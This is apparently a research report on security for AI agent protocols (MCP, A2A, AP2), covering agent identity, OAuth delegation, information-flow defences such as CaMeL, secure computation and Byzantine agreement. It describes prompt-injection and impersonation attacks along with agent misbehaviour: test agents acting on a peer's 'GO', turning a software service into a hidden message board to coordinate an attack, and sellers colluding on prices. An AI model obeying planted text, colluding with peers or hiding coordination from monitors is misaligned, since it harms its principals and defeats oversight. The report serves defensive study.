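Some of OpenAI's test agents improvised digital signatures to guard against impostors. Businesses whose agents deal with strangers need to settle such safeguards in advance. They can do this with an interaction protocol, a set of rules for how agents identify themselves, exchange messages and hand over authority. A protocol can make some attacks fail from the start, whereas a monitor can only react after something suspicious has happened.

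The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A) lets one agent pass work to another. Ghumare (2026) explains in *A2A v1.0* that A2A assumes the other agent is opaque. The agent that passes on the work sees a description of the other agent and the progress of the task, but not the other agent's model, memory, tools or plans.

Suppose a traveller in Boston asks an AI assistant to book a flight to Chicago next Friday for at most 300 dollars. The assistant has to find the airline's agent, check that it is genuine, request the booking and have a separate payment agent pay for it. The assistant and the airline's agent communicate through A2A, and the airline's agent uses MCP to reach the reservation system.

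### Finding the airline's agent

An A2A agent has an agent card, a file that the agent's owner usually publishes at a fixed address on the owner's website. The card gives the agent's name and skills, the addresses that accept requests, and the ways a caller can prove its identity. A2A has no standard registry of agents, so an assistant looking for an airline's agent has to trust whoever runs the catalogue it searches, unless it already knows the airline's website.

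An attacker could copy the airline's card and change only the address for requests, so that the assistant sends the traveller's details to the attacker. The security company Palo Alto Networks calls this shadowing, according to Ghumare. A digital signature protects the card against such changes. The airline puts the card into a standard form, with the fields in a fixed order and no unnecessary spaces, so that copies with the same content match exactly. It signs the result with a secret key, and the assistant checks the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if anyone has changed the address.

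However, the attacker could sign the altered card with a different key and produce a valid signature, so the assistant needs to know which key belongs to the airline. It can't just fetch the key from the location listed in the card, because the attacker may have written the card. The A2A specification therefore separates checking the signature from deciding whether to trust the organisation behind the key.

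The card can also carry a prompt injection, because its descriptions and example requests may end up in the assistant's context. A signature doesn't help if the planted text was there when the airline signed the card.

### Opening a connection

The assistant next opens an encrypted connection to the address on the card. The airline's server presents a certificate in which a recognised authority confirms that a key belongs to the airline's web domain. The server also proves that it holds that key. The connection stops outsiders from reading the traveller's passport number or altering messages on the way. It doesn't stop a fraudster with a lookalike domain, since anyone can get a valid certificate for a domain they own.

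A2A handles identity at the connection level rather than inside messages (Red Hat, 2025). The assistant attaches its credentials to each request, so if the airline's agent later forwards the assistant's message to a hotel's agent, the message carries no proof of who wrote it. Signing individual messages, as some of OpenAI's agents did, would help prove who wrote them.

### Asking for a booking

The airline now needs to know on whose behalf the assistant is acting. Many services handle this with OAuth, a standard for giving software limited access to an account. The assistant sends the traveller to the airline's login page, so it never sees the traveller's password. The page lists the permissions the assistant is requesting, which might include booking flights but not changing the account's email address. If the traveller agrees, the airline's authorisation server issues a one-time code. The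 assistant exchanges the code for an access token, a string of characters that it attaches to its requests.

A2A lets each agent choose its own authentication method. Its 2025 specification requires servers to authenticate every request but leaves others to define how a caller gets its credentials. MCP is more prescriptive. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) contains its current rules, which adapt OAuth to agents and tools, and Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) matches those rules to attacks. The "client" in the table is the software that makes requests for the agent.

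| Attack | MCP's rule |
| --- | --- |
| A thief steals a token | Tokens should expire quickly |
| Someone intercepts the one-time code | The client must commit to a secret when it starts the login and reveal it when it redeems the code |
| A dishonest authorisation server gets the client to send it another server's code | The client must remember which server it started with, and compare that with the issuer named in the response |
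| Someone presents a token at a service it wasn't meant for | Each token names its intended server, and every other server must reject it |
| An intermediary gives an unfamiliar app access that the user never approved | The intermediary must ask the user to approve each newly registered app |

The last attack exploits a confused deputy, a program that uses its legitimate authority for the wrong party. It relies partly on a method that lets new apps register themselves automatically. MCP's maintainers deprecated that method in July 2026 but kept it working for older software, and the protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that the attack still applies to some intermediaries. The replacement identifies an app by a web address, but for apps that run on the user's computer, it can't by itself stop another program on that computer from posing as the app.

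When the reservation system asks a partner airline for a connecting seat, the rule about intended servers requires it to get a separate token for the partner's service. It may not pass on the token it received, because a dishonest partner could use that token to make more bookings.

MCP uses bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them, much like the exposed credentials that OpenAI's agents found. Expiry and limited permissions reduce the damage from theft, so a stolen token that allows only bookings and expires in an hour is far less useful than a stolen password. MCP also advises agents to start with few permissions and ask for more when they need them. For example, if the assistant tries to add a suitcase without permission, the server can reply with the name of the permission it needs, and the assistant can ask the traveller to approve it.

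In A2A, the booking becomes a task with its own identifier. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) notes that A2A 1.0 requires the server to check the caller's authority on every operation, so knowing a booking's identifier isn't enough to read or cancel it. The server should also give the same answer whether the booking doesn't exist or the caller isn't allowed to see it. Otherwise, a stranger could try many identifiers and learn which were real.

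If the airline's agent needs an approval or a credential partway through a task, it can put the task on hold in a state called "authorisation required", and the assistant can pass the request to the traveller. The traveller should send any credential directly to the agent that asked for it, because every agent in between could read a credential sent through the messages. Putting a task on hold grants no authority, and a credential given for one request doesn't automatically cover later ones.

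After the booking, the airline's agent can send updates to a web address the assistant has registered. An attacker might send a fake cancellation notice to make the assistant buy another ticket. To prevent this, each update has to include a secret the assistant supplied, and the assistant has to check that the update concerns a task it created.

### Paying up to 300 dollars

Online payment systems are designed for a person to click "buy". The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google Cloud and PayPal are developing to work alongside A2A, replaces the click with signed statements called mandates. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes how mandates work when nobody is present to approve the final purchase.

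First, the traveller reviews the limits on a trusted screen, which no language model may control. The flight must be from Boston to Chicago on Friday and cost at most 300 dollars. The traveller's approval produces two signed "open" mandates, one for the purchase and one for the payment. Both contain the payment agent's public key, so a thief who copies them can't use them without the matching secret key. They should also expire as soon as the agent could reasonably have finished.

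The airline then signs an offer, such as a particular flight for $284. The payment agent completes and signs two "closed" mandates for that offer. They include a hash of the offer, so if the airline substituted a different flight or price, the hash would no longer match. The airline checks that the offer is the one it made and that it meets the traveller's limits on the purchase. The company that holds the traveller's card details checks the limits on the payment. Afterwards the payment agent gets signed receipts, which can serve as evidence in a dispute.

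The specification treats every agent as a potential attacker and requires deterministic code to do all the checking. These checks would stop a prompt injection from making the payment agent spend $3,000, but not from making it book a $299 flight at 5 a.m., unless the traveller had set limits on flight times.

An agent must not use the same open mandate for a second purchase unless the first was rejected. The agent itself has to follow this rule, so a faulty one might buy 284-dollar tickets from two airlines. Each airline would see a valid purchase under 300 dollars, but the traveller would have spent 568 dollars. The company holding the card details sees both payments, so it is in the best position to refuse the second.

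The traveller also has to authorise the payment agent directly, because version 0.2 leaves delegation between agents out of scope. If the mandates named the assistant instead, it would have no standard way to pass them on. This is a significant gap, since much of what agents do is delegate.

### Protections that developers can leave out

Many of these protections are optional. An MCP server doesn't have to use authorisation, and the rules in the table apply only if it does. Under the specification, developers should instead take credentials from the computer's settings when the server runs on the same computer as the agent. specification.website's *A2A agent cards* lists the signature and the methods for authenticating callers as optional fields of an A2A card. A sample agent from A2A's JavaScript software kit, reproduced by Ghumare, has authentication switched off, and developers often start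 by copying samples.

Some of this is reasonable, since a public timetable doesn't need a login and a protocol that required one for everything would probably attract fewer users. But as a result, customers can infer very little about security from "supports MCP" or "supports A2A". Palo Alto Networks' *Safeguarding AI Agents* similarly attributes A2A's main risks to how people implement and use it, including poor credential checks.

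MCP's labels for tools are also optional. A server can mark a tool as read-only or destructive so that the agent's software knows when to ask the user for confirmation. If a label is missing, the software is supposed to assume the tool is destructive. But a dishonest server can label a tool read-only and delete the user's files anyway, as Model Context Protocol (2026) acknowledges. The software should therefore ignore labels from servers it doesn't trust. In practice, most of it trusts any server the user has installed.

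Even accurate labels wouldn't show the dangers of combining tools, which, like agents, can be safe individually but unsafe together. Suppose the assistant can read the traveller's email, browse the web and send messages. Each tool is fairly safe alone, but with all three, an instruction planted on a web page could make the assistant send private emails to a stranger. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Researchers have demonstrated a related attack, in which the instruction was in a calendar event and the assistant could also run code. Users often combine tools from several servers, so no single server's operator can see the danger.

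The July 2026 revision of MCP makes it easier to enforce rules from outside the agent. According to the release announcement from Model Context Protocol (2026), each request over the web now has to name the tool in its header, which network equipment can read without opening the message. The airline could therefore have its gateway block any request to delete bookings, whatever the agent had decided. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) says requests should also name the software that sends them, but this name is just text the sender fills in, so it isn't proof of the sender's identity without a token.

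### Whose agent is it?

An agent could skip most of these steps by logging in with the traveller's password. The airline's records would then show that the traveller booked the flight, even if the assistant or one of its subagents had booked it, so nobody could use those records to settle a dispute over who made the booking. The airline couldn't block the agent without also locking out the traveller, and the agent could do anything the account allowed, such as spending all the traveller's loyalty points.

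The agent therefore needs an identity of its own. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an identifier to each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. The paper compares these to aircraft identifiers, which pick out one Boeing 747 but also lead to information about others of the same type. Someone dealing with an agent could look up its safety certifications or find out whom to contact if it malfunctioned. An agent trying to hide won't volunteer its identifier, so the scheme helps against bad actors only if services refuse or restrict agents without one.

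An identifier shows which agent is calling, but not who gave it authority. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* points out that the caller an A2A server authenticates may be a coordinating service acting for another user. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending OAuth with three linked tokens. One identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and a delegation token states that this user has authorised this agent to do certain things. The airline could then record that the assistant made the booking, that the traveller had authorised it, and what the limits were. It could also cancel the delegation without closing the account.

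South and colleagues also want users to be able to state permissions in ordinary language, which software would translate into precise rules. This is convenient, but a mistranslation would give the agent valid authority to do the wrong thing. If the traveller asked for "something cheap on Friday" and the software set a limit of 900 dollars, every later check would enforce that limit. The traveller should therefore see and approve the rules, as AP2 requires for payments.

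### Letting agents choose their own formats

MCP and A2A standardise the form of a message much more than its meaning. For example, an A2A agent card describes an agent's skills with names, tags and examples, so a language model often has to judge whether "regional fares" covers a flight to Chicago. Using a model to interpret every message is slow and expensive, but nobody can write a fixed format for every request in advance.

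Marro, La Malfa and colleagues (2024) proposed a compromise called Agora in *A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models*. Agents use ordinary language for rare requests. If a kind of request becomes common, they negotiate a format for it, describe it in a shared document and write conventional code to handle it. Each document has a hash, so two agents can confirm they are using the same one. In a demonstration with 100 agents, Agora cost about a fifth as much as using ordinary language for everything.

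Agora could improve security in one respect, because a simple program that accepts only a date and a destination can't follow an instruction planted in either. But an agent takes a new risk when it writes and runs code to implement a stranger's document. The hash confirms only that both agents have the same document, which could still be harmful.

### Authentic messages can still be wrong

Everything described so far helps establish who sent a message and what the sender may do, but cannot establish that the message is true, harmless or should be obeyed. In each of these examples, the airline's agent really does send the message.

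| Message from the airline's agent | What the protocol can prove | What it can't prove |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only one seat is left at 284 dollars | The airline's agent sent this | The airline has only one seat left |
| Here is a program that displays the boarding pass | Nobody altered the program on the way | The program is harmless |
| The assistant should cancel the traveller's hotel | The sender is allowed to discuss this booking | The assistant should do it |

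The third message might come from an airline employee, a mistake by the airline's model, or a prompt injection in a document that the airline's agent read. The assistant couldn't use the signature or the token to tell which. An encrypted connection protects everything sent over it from tampering, including planted instructions.

One of OpenAI's agents has already treated a peer's "GO" as authorisation. A signature on the message would not have made the order legitimate, and might have made it more convincing.

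Verifying an agent's identity is useful even though it doesn't prove the agent is honest. It discourages lying, because a traveller who knows which airline lied can complain, demand a refund or stop dealing with it. But this deterrent depends on identities being hard to replace. If a dishonest seller can create a new agent with a new key in seconds, blocking the old one achieves little. These remedies also come only after the harm, which may be enough for an overpriced ticket but not for deleted data.

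Protocols can also require safeguards that they cannot enforce. The previous revision of MCP (Model Context Protocol, 2025) requires an agent's software to get the user's consent before using any tool, but states that the protocol itself can't enforce its security principles, so developers have to build the safeguards into their own software. Stronger proposals would restrict where information from an untrusted source can go, or use cryptography to prove facts about how an agent produced a message.

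### Where the standards stand in late 2026

The main protocols, MCP and A2A, now belong to the same foundation. The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, formed the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025 with MCP as one of its first projects. A2A joined on 17 August 2026, as the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) announced. By then the foundation had 247 member organisations, according to the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members* (2026). Developers download MCP's main software kits nearly half a billion times a month, and more than 150 organisations support A2A. Huawei has adopted A2A for communication between its phones' assistant and the agents inside apps.

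Official standards for agent identity are much less advanced. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). It proposes a project to demonstrate how organisations could apply existing identity standards to agents. NIST also launched a broader AI Agent Standards Initiative that month (National Law Review, *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative*, 2026). The concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), which describes a NIST conference session scheduled for 10 November on the feedback and next steps.

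The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, is also at the drafting stage. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) recommends ways for agents to use OAuth and existing methods of identifying software, instead of new protocols. Kasselman and colleagues work for companies including Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and Okta. An IETF working group has adopted the draft for further development, but it is not yet a standard. Relying on existing standards is probably wise, since engineers have spent years finding their flaws. But OAuth was developed around apps that behave as their code specifies, and a valid token doesn't stop an agent from changing how it uses that token.

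MCP uses OAuth 2.1, which is still an IETF draft, as is the method MCP now prefers for identifying apps. The table's rule that authorisation servers "should" name themselves in their responses is only a recommendation, so a client often has to proceed without that check if the name is missing. MCP's maintainers expect a future revision to make the name compulsory.

New rules also take time to reach working agents. A2A 1.0 settled how to sign and check an agent card in March 2026, but its JavaScript SDK didn't fully support the new version until July. Many agents will support both versions for a while, and a request that doesn't state its version is treated as using the older one.

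## Which stronger guarantees have been proposed for interactions between agents?

An authentic message can still lead an agent to do something harmful, so researchers have proposed guarantees that go further than authentication. Most of these guarantees come from older work on computer security, cryptography and distributed computing, and it isn't obvious that they still hold when the agents are language models.

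### Labels that limit what untrusted text can do

Information-flow control labels each piece of data with its origin, carries the labels along when data is combined, and checks them before every action. Suppose a manager asks an assistant to send Julie a summary of all the job applicants, and one application contains planted text telling the assistant to email the list to a stranger. A filter that looks for suspicious text might miss this. Information-flow control aims to prevent text in an application from adding an action to the assistant's plan, however persuasive the text is.

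CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, does this with two language models, following an idea Willison proposed in 2023. A planning model receives only the manager's request and writes a short program that fetches the applications, has them summarised and sends the summary to Julie. A quarantined model reads the applications and writes the summary, but it can't use tools. A conventional program called the interpreter runs the plan and tracks which values came from untrusted sources. Operators can also add policies, such as a rule that applicants' details may go only to staff. Planted text could still distort the summary, because the guarantee covers which actions happen and not what the data contains.

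The guarantee assumes that the manager's request is trustworthy and that the interpreter tracks labels correctly. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found a gap in the tracking. A plan might start by setting "approved" to "no" and change it to "yes" only if an untrusted email says so. If the email doesn't, the value stays "no" and keeps its trusted label, even though the email determined it.

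On AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection, *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but that it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. *AgentSys* (2026) reports almost the same result with GPT-4o-mini, and an undefended agent completed more than twice as many tasks. Both papers present rival defences, so their researchers had little reason to optimise CaMeL's performance. Turning on CaMeL's policies also reduces task completion. Garby and colleagues, who have a competing system too, found that it then succeeded in 18 of 48 attempts at banking tasks.

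Much of this loss comes from having to plan before seeing any data. If the manager says "do what Tom's email asks", the planning model can't write a useful program because it isn't allowed to read the email. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) points out that agents often have good reasons to follow instructions in outside documents, and suggests looser labels for documents signed by a known maintainer. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) lets a subagent use tools freely until it reads something untrusted, and restricts it only afterwards. With policies on, this approach completed 8 of 21 Slack tasks in AgentDojo, only one more than CaMeL, according to Garby and colleagues.

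### When labelled data passes between agents

Running CaMeL in every agent doesn't protect the group. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues showed this in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), where agents summarised job applicants. An orchestrator got the applicants' data from a database agent and correctly treated it as untrusted. It then pasted the summary, including text planted in the data, into a request to a notification agent. The notification agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its planning model read the planted text and added an email to an outsider.

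Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They prove that it is possible in any tree-shaped system with at least two agents and a tool that returns untrusted data, as long as the agents can use one tool's result in a request to another.

The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits every request into an instruction, such as "send the provided content to the recipient", and the content itself, which travels separately and can't be read by the receiving agent's planning model. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the labels travel with the data. The table shows how often attacks succeeded in 949 attempts per model and arrangement.

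| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Multi-CaMeL stopped about nine more attacks than separate CaMeL agents did, all of which exploited the boundary between agents. An attacker who targeted that boundary would probably succeed more often against separate agents. GPT-5.5's perfect score without any defence is less impressive because the attacks were fixed in advance. In a large public competition where people could adapt their attacks, every leading model failed against some of them.

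On a second benchmark, about industrial equipment, putting CaMeL in each agent lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, the drops were 13.4 and 0.85 points, so the loss may shrink as models get better at planning ahead. Some tasks failed because subagents couldn't find the requested data and returned other data instead, such as data for different dates. The orchestrator had fixed its plan in advance, so it carried on with the wrong data.

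Multi-CaMeL has only been worked out for trees, in which each agent takes requests from a single parent. Peers that write to a shared file have no parent whose instructions they can trust by default. Untrusted data can also determine which of the plan's actions the agents take.

### Computing a result without sharing the data

Secure multi-party computation lets several parties compute a result from their private data while revealing only the result, as *Private Agent-Based Modeling* (2024) explains. Two assistants could use it to find a time when both their principals are free without exchanging calendars, which might reveal a medical appointment or a job interview.

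A method by Freedman, Nissim and Pinkas, outlined in *Privacy-Preserving Trust Management Mechanisms from Private Matching Schemes* (2013), finds the items that two lists have in common. Say that Alice is free at 10, 14 and 16 o'clock and Bob at 11 and 14. Alice's assistant writes down a polynomial that equals zero at exactly her free hours:

p(x) = (x − 10)(x − 14)(x − 16).

It encrypts the polynomial's coefficients and sends them to Bob's assistant. The encryption is homomorphic, which means that Bob's assistant can do arithmetic on the encrypted numbers without being able to read them. For each of Bob's free hours b, it picks a random number r and computes the encrypted value of

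r × p(b) + b.

At 14 o'clock, p is 0, so the result is 14. At 11 o'clock, p is 15, so the result is 15r + 11, which looks random because the arithmetic wraps around at a very large number. Alice's assistant decrypts both results and recognises 14 as one of her free hours. It learns that Bob has one other free hour, but not which one.

This method assumes that both assistants follow the procedure and tell the truth. If Alice's assistant claimed that she was free all day, it would learn all of Bob's free hours. Versions that require more computation can detect or prevent departures from the procedure, but none can check whether Alice is really free.

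Comparing two calendars takes little computation, but more complex tasks can be slow. In *Scalability Evaluation of Secure Computations for Multi-Issue Negotiation*, Sakuma, Okuhara and Kawachi (2025) had 17 software agents negotiate in this way on a laptop, which took about three hours. The agents used simple search rules rather than language models. Some schemes also need a majority of participants to be honest, and *Protecting Privacy through Distributed Computation in Multi-agent Decision Making* (2014) notes that one such scheme gives no privacy with only two agents.

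Agents that talk freely can also leak private data in conversation, a threat that Schroeder de Witt says cryptographers don't usually consider. An assistant that has seen the calendar can mention the job interview, so the calendar has to stay out of the language model's context, and a conventional program has to do the computation. *AgentCrypt* (2025) applies this idea to language-model agents. It assumes that an attacker controls everything the model writes, and relies on a separate, deterministic layer to decide what to encrypt.

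### Proving something without revealing why

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. In a well-known example, Alice is colour-blind and Bob claims that two balls, which look identical to her, have different colours. Alice hides the balls behind her back, either swaps them or doesn't, then shows them again and asks Bob whether she swapped them. Bob can always tell if the colours differ, but if they are the same he has to guess, and would answer correctly 20 times in a row about once in a million attempts.

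Alice ends up convinced that the colours differ but doesn't learn what they are. She knew the right answer to each of her questions, so she could have written out the whole conversation without Bob. Cryptographers define a proof as zero-knowledge if someone without the prover's knowledge could produce conversations that look the same.

An agent could use such a proof to show that its principal can afford a purchase without revealing the principal's bank balance, provided the bank has signed it. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) suggests another use, letting a powerful model help someone without giving away enough information to copy the model. Each proof covers only the exact statement being proved, so a proof that the principal can afford the purchase doesn't show that the principal wants it.

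### Questioning a stronger agent

Alice was able to check Bob's claim even though he could see something she couldn't. In an interactive proof, a weak but trusted verifier questions a stronger, untrusted prover and accepts or rejects its claim. The proof has to be complete, meaning that an honest prover can nearly always get a true claim accepted. It also has to be sound, meaning that no prover, however clever, has more than a small chance of getting a false claim accepted.

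Classical interactive proofs need a mathematically precise claim. "This program does what the customer asked for" is not precise, so nobody can work out in advance what the verifier should ask. Hammond and Adam-Day instead train neural networks to find the right questions. They reward the verifier for reaching the right verdict and the prover for getting every claim accepted, true or not.

A valid proof system provably corresponds to an approximate equilibrium of this game, in which the verifier commits to a strategy and the prover then responds as well as it can. For this result to hold, the verifier must do well even on the hardest input. Ordinary training improves average performance, which is enough only for sufficiently regular problems.

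In the main experiment, GPT-4o-mini judged whether Python programs met their specifications, with GPT-4o as the prover. Half of the programs contained a subtle bug, typically a change of about seven characters. The best protocols improved accuracy by around 11% over a verifier trained alone. However, the lone verifier also became much more accurate when the researchers changed the training so that the correct answer sometimes replaced the verifier's guess. Some of the original advantage may therefore have come from a flaw in how the lone verifier was trained.

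In a smaller experiment, the task was to decide whether two networks of about ten points had the same pattern of connections. Verifiers that could question one prover learned to answer almost perfectly. In a zero-knowledge version, the conversations tended to leak less as the researchers increased the prover's penalty for leaking. Hammond and Adam-Day say their methods should not yet be considered a guarantee of safety. They also warn that the training rewards a powerful model for misleading a weaker one, a skill that might work on people too.

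### What collusion does to the questioning

With two provers, the verifier can cross-examine them like suspects in separate rooms. The provers may agree on a story beforehand, but neither hears the questions put to the other, so their answers have to fit that story, and the verifier can check it in random places. In theory, this lets a verifier check harder claims than it could with one prover.

If the provers can talk during questioning, they can agree on a new story for each question. They then amount to a single prover, and a verifier that relied on keeping them apart may accept false claims.

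Hammond and Adam-Day's theorem allows the provers to share a strategy and a source of random numbers, so using two copies of one model doesn't by itself break the guarantee. A hidden channel between the provers does break it, and keeping agents apart can be difficult in practice, as OpenAI found when its test agents turned a service for installing software into a message board.

Debate, in which two provers argue for opposite answers, is vulnerable even without a channel between the provers. It works only if each prover tries to expose the other's mistakes. If they protect each other instead, the verifier may miss a mistake that either could have pointed out.

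### Agreement when some agents are faulty

When agents of equal standing have to agree on something, such as whether to approve a payment, a faulty agent might tell different agents different things. Computer scientists call such faults Byzantine, after *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), in which some of the generals planning an attack are traitors.

Three agents can't guarantee agreement if one of them is a traitor. If C tells A "yes" and B "no", and B reports its answer to A, A can't tell whether C gave two different answers or B is lying. B is in the same position. Adding an honest agent D solves the problem, because A, B and D can compare what C told each of them and go with the majority. If C told D "yes", all three will record "yes".

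In 1980, Pease, Shostak and Lamport, in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, proved the general rule. If messages are unsigned, n agents can be sure of reaching agreement despite f faulty ones only if

n ≥ 3f + 1.

Ten agents can therefore tolerate three faults. To tolerate f faults, the method takes f + 1 rounds of messages, in which agents report what they heard, then what others say they heard, and so on. Signatures make this easier, because B can show A the "no" that C signed. According to Lamport's later notes on the paper, 2f + 1 agents are enough with signatures, so ten could tolerate four faults.

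The theorem proves that a suitable procedure exists, but it doesn't guarantee that agents will follow it. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026) found that a single Byzantine agent was enough to make agreement collapse among language-model agents. In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) asked 15 honest agents running on a small Llama model to agree on a whole number from 0 to 50. The agents agreed in 7 of 10 trials with no attackers and in 1 of 10 with two attackers, although by the formula they could have tolerated seven attackers.

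Anand and Pappas then added a conventional program that threw out the highest and lowest proposals before the honest agents saw them. With two attackers, the agents now agreed in all 10 trials. This worked even when the program overestimated the number of attackers. The attackers in these tests always pushed towards the extremes, which the program removes, so a subtler attacker might do better.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) argues that the classical guarantees don't apply to language-model agents, partly because their outputs are random and the number of compromised agents can change. This seems too strong. The theorem allows faulty agents to do anything, including behave randomly, and a conventional program can run the procedure for the honest ones. The changing number of compromised agents is a more serious objection.

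Plans are also harder to filter than numbers, because they can't be ordered from highest to lowest. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) deals with this by having evaluator agents score every proposed answer, then combining the scores so that a dishonest minority of evaluators can't distort the result much.

### Why ten copies may not count as ten

A group of ten agents can tolerate three faults, but copies of one model often fail together. If each agent has a 5% chance of failing, four or more will fail in about 0.1% of cases if their failures are independent, but in 5% of cases if the same planted text makes them all fail together. The procedure may then produce agreement on the wrong answer.

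Real copies fall between these extremes. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, had copies of a small Llama model bet on the answers to factual questions, and found a correlation of about 0.70 between their errors. They converted this into an effective number of independent forecasters:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ),

where N is the number of agents and ρ is the correlation. For ten agents this gives about 1.4, and adding more copies can never raise it much above that. The number isn't something to put into 3f + 1, since it describes average errors and the theorem concerns the worst case. But it does suggest that votes from ten copies contain little more information than one.

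Mixing different small models lowered the correlation to 0.40, which raises the effective number to about 2.2. Mixing models from different companies may help less than one would hope. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Some of the models may have seen some of the answers in training, which would affect those figures.

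The same problem affects sources of information. If ten agents check a supplier's bank details on ten websites that all copied one forged notice, they have a single source. *Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions* (2026) proposes that, before an agent acts on a value, the system count how many separately controlled sources an attacker would have to corrupt, rather than how many documents there are. This depends on knowing who controls each source, which is often hard to find out.

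### Could general intelligence first appear in a network?

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) want to make a whole market of agents safe, partly because they think artificial general intelligence (AGI) may first appear in a network of agents that each lack it but have complementary skills. They call this the "patchwork AGI hypothesis", where AGI means the ability to do any task that people routinely do.

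The argument is mainly economic. A powerful general model costs too much for most tasks, so businesses will buy cheaper specialists, and standard protocols will make it easy for these specialists to use one another's services. General intelligence could then emerge gradually as skills accumulate, or suddenly when a better orchestrator combines existing skills. Either way, there might be no single system for a developer to test and no clear moment when it arrived.

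Whether this happens depends on how the cost of one capable model compares with that of coordinating many narrow ones. Tomašev and colleagues support their case by noting that most models could only do software tasks that take people less than three hours. Single agents can now do much longer tasks, which makes the hypothesis less likely. But the safeguards they propose don't depend on the hypothesis, since agents could also do harm together at lower levels of ability.

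### Deposits, reputation and walls

One proposal is a sandboxed market, in which agents trade with one another but can reach the outside world only through monitored gates. Every agent has an identity tied to a legal owner. Agents that behave well gain a reputation that gives them access to better work, and agents that breach trust quickly lose access. Before taking on a high-stakes task, an agent has to pay a deposit, which it loses if an independent AI overseer finds that it acted maliciously or negligently.

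A deposit deters cheating only if it exceeds the gain from cheating divided by the chance of getting caught. If an agent could gain 200 dollars and would get caught 10% of the time, the deposit would have to be more than 2,000 dollars. A deposit that large makes the overseer's mistakes expensive for honest agents. If the overseer wrongly took the deposit on 1% of honest jobs, honest agents would lose an average of 20 dollars per job. Deposits also deter only those who care about losing money. The agent's owner presumably does, but an agent that has picked up some other goal may not.

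Reputation has similar weaknesses. A dishonest seller can behave well in a hundred small sales and then cheat in a large one. Careful agents may also be slower and more expensive than careless ones. Tomašev and colleagues suggest safety certificates that let careful agents charge more, but acknowledge that the risks of complex tasks are hard to estimate in advance.

Other rules apply to the market as a whole. A fee could discourage agents from filling a shared database with redundant text. Automatic circuit breakers could slow or stop trading if, for example, transactions suddenly multiplied or one group took over most of the computing power. Internal walls could prevent an agent that runs code from directly calling one that holds data.

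The market can't be completely sealed off, because agents that can't affect the outside world are of little use. Tomašev and colleagues want people to approve important actions, but accept that agents could produce more requests than people can check. Whoever runs the market also has great power over it, and could misuse that power or lose it to the agents.

Tomašev and colleagues argue that a market may be easier to govern than a single powerful AI, because regulators can see transactions but can't see an AI's internal reasoning. But Schroeder de Witt warns that coordination can look exactly like innocent interaction, even to someone who sees every message. Nobody has tested the full market proposal, and many of its parts don't exist yet.

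### Outside attackers and emergent goals

Most of these guarantees were designed for attackers who are outside the group or make up a minority of it, so they may not hold if most members share an emergent goal.

| Proposal | Against planted text or a few dishonest agents | Against a goal that most agents share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information-flow rules | Stop untrusted text from adding actions | Can slow the goal's spread, but trust planning models that already have it |
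| Multi-party computation and zero-knowledge proofs | Protect private data and prove exact statements | No protection, and they may hide the group's dealings from a monitor |
| Interactive proofs | Expose false claims that the verifier can test | Can still work, but cross-examination fails if the provers can communicate |
| Fault-tolerant agreement | Tolerates just under a third of the agents, or just under half with signatures | Fails |
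| Sandboxed markets | Exclude or fine dishonest agents | Can limit the group's effects if someone has specified the harm |

Information-flow rules might have helped against the attack on Hugging Face. Under strict rules, notes on the message board would have counted as untrusted data, so an agent that read "GO" could not have added an attack to its plan. But such rules would have made the hacking test almost impossible, because an agent looking for a way into a program has to change its plans based on what it finds. Fault-tolerant agreement would not have helped, because most of the agents active on the board as the attack grew had joined it.

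The sellers that kept prices high in Anthropic's experiment are even harder to stop with these methods. When they had no private channel, they matched one another's prices without needing planted text, false claims or stolen data, and each served its own principal. Of these proposals, only the market rules target the group's effect on everyone else. Applying those rules would still require someone to decide how high a price must be to count as harm.

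## How is a group of agents tested against attack?

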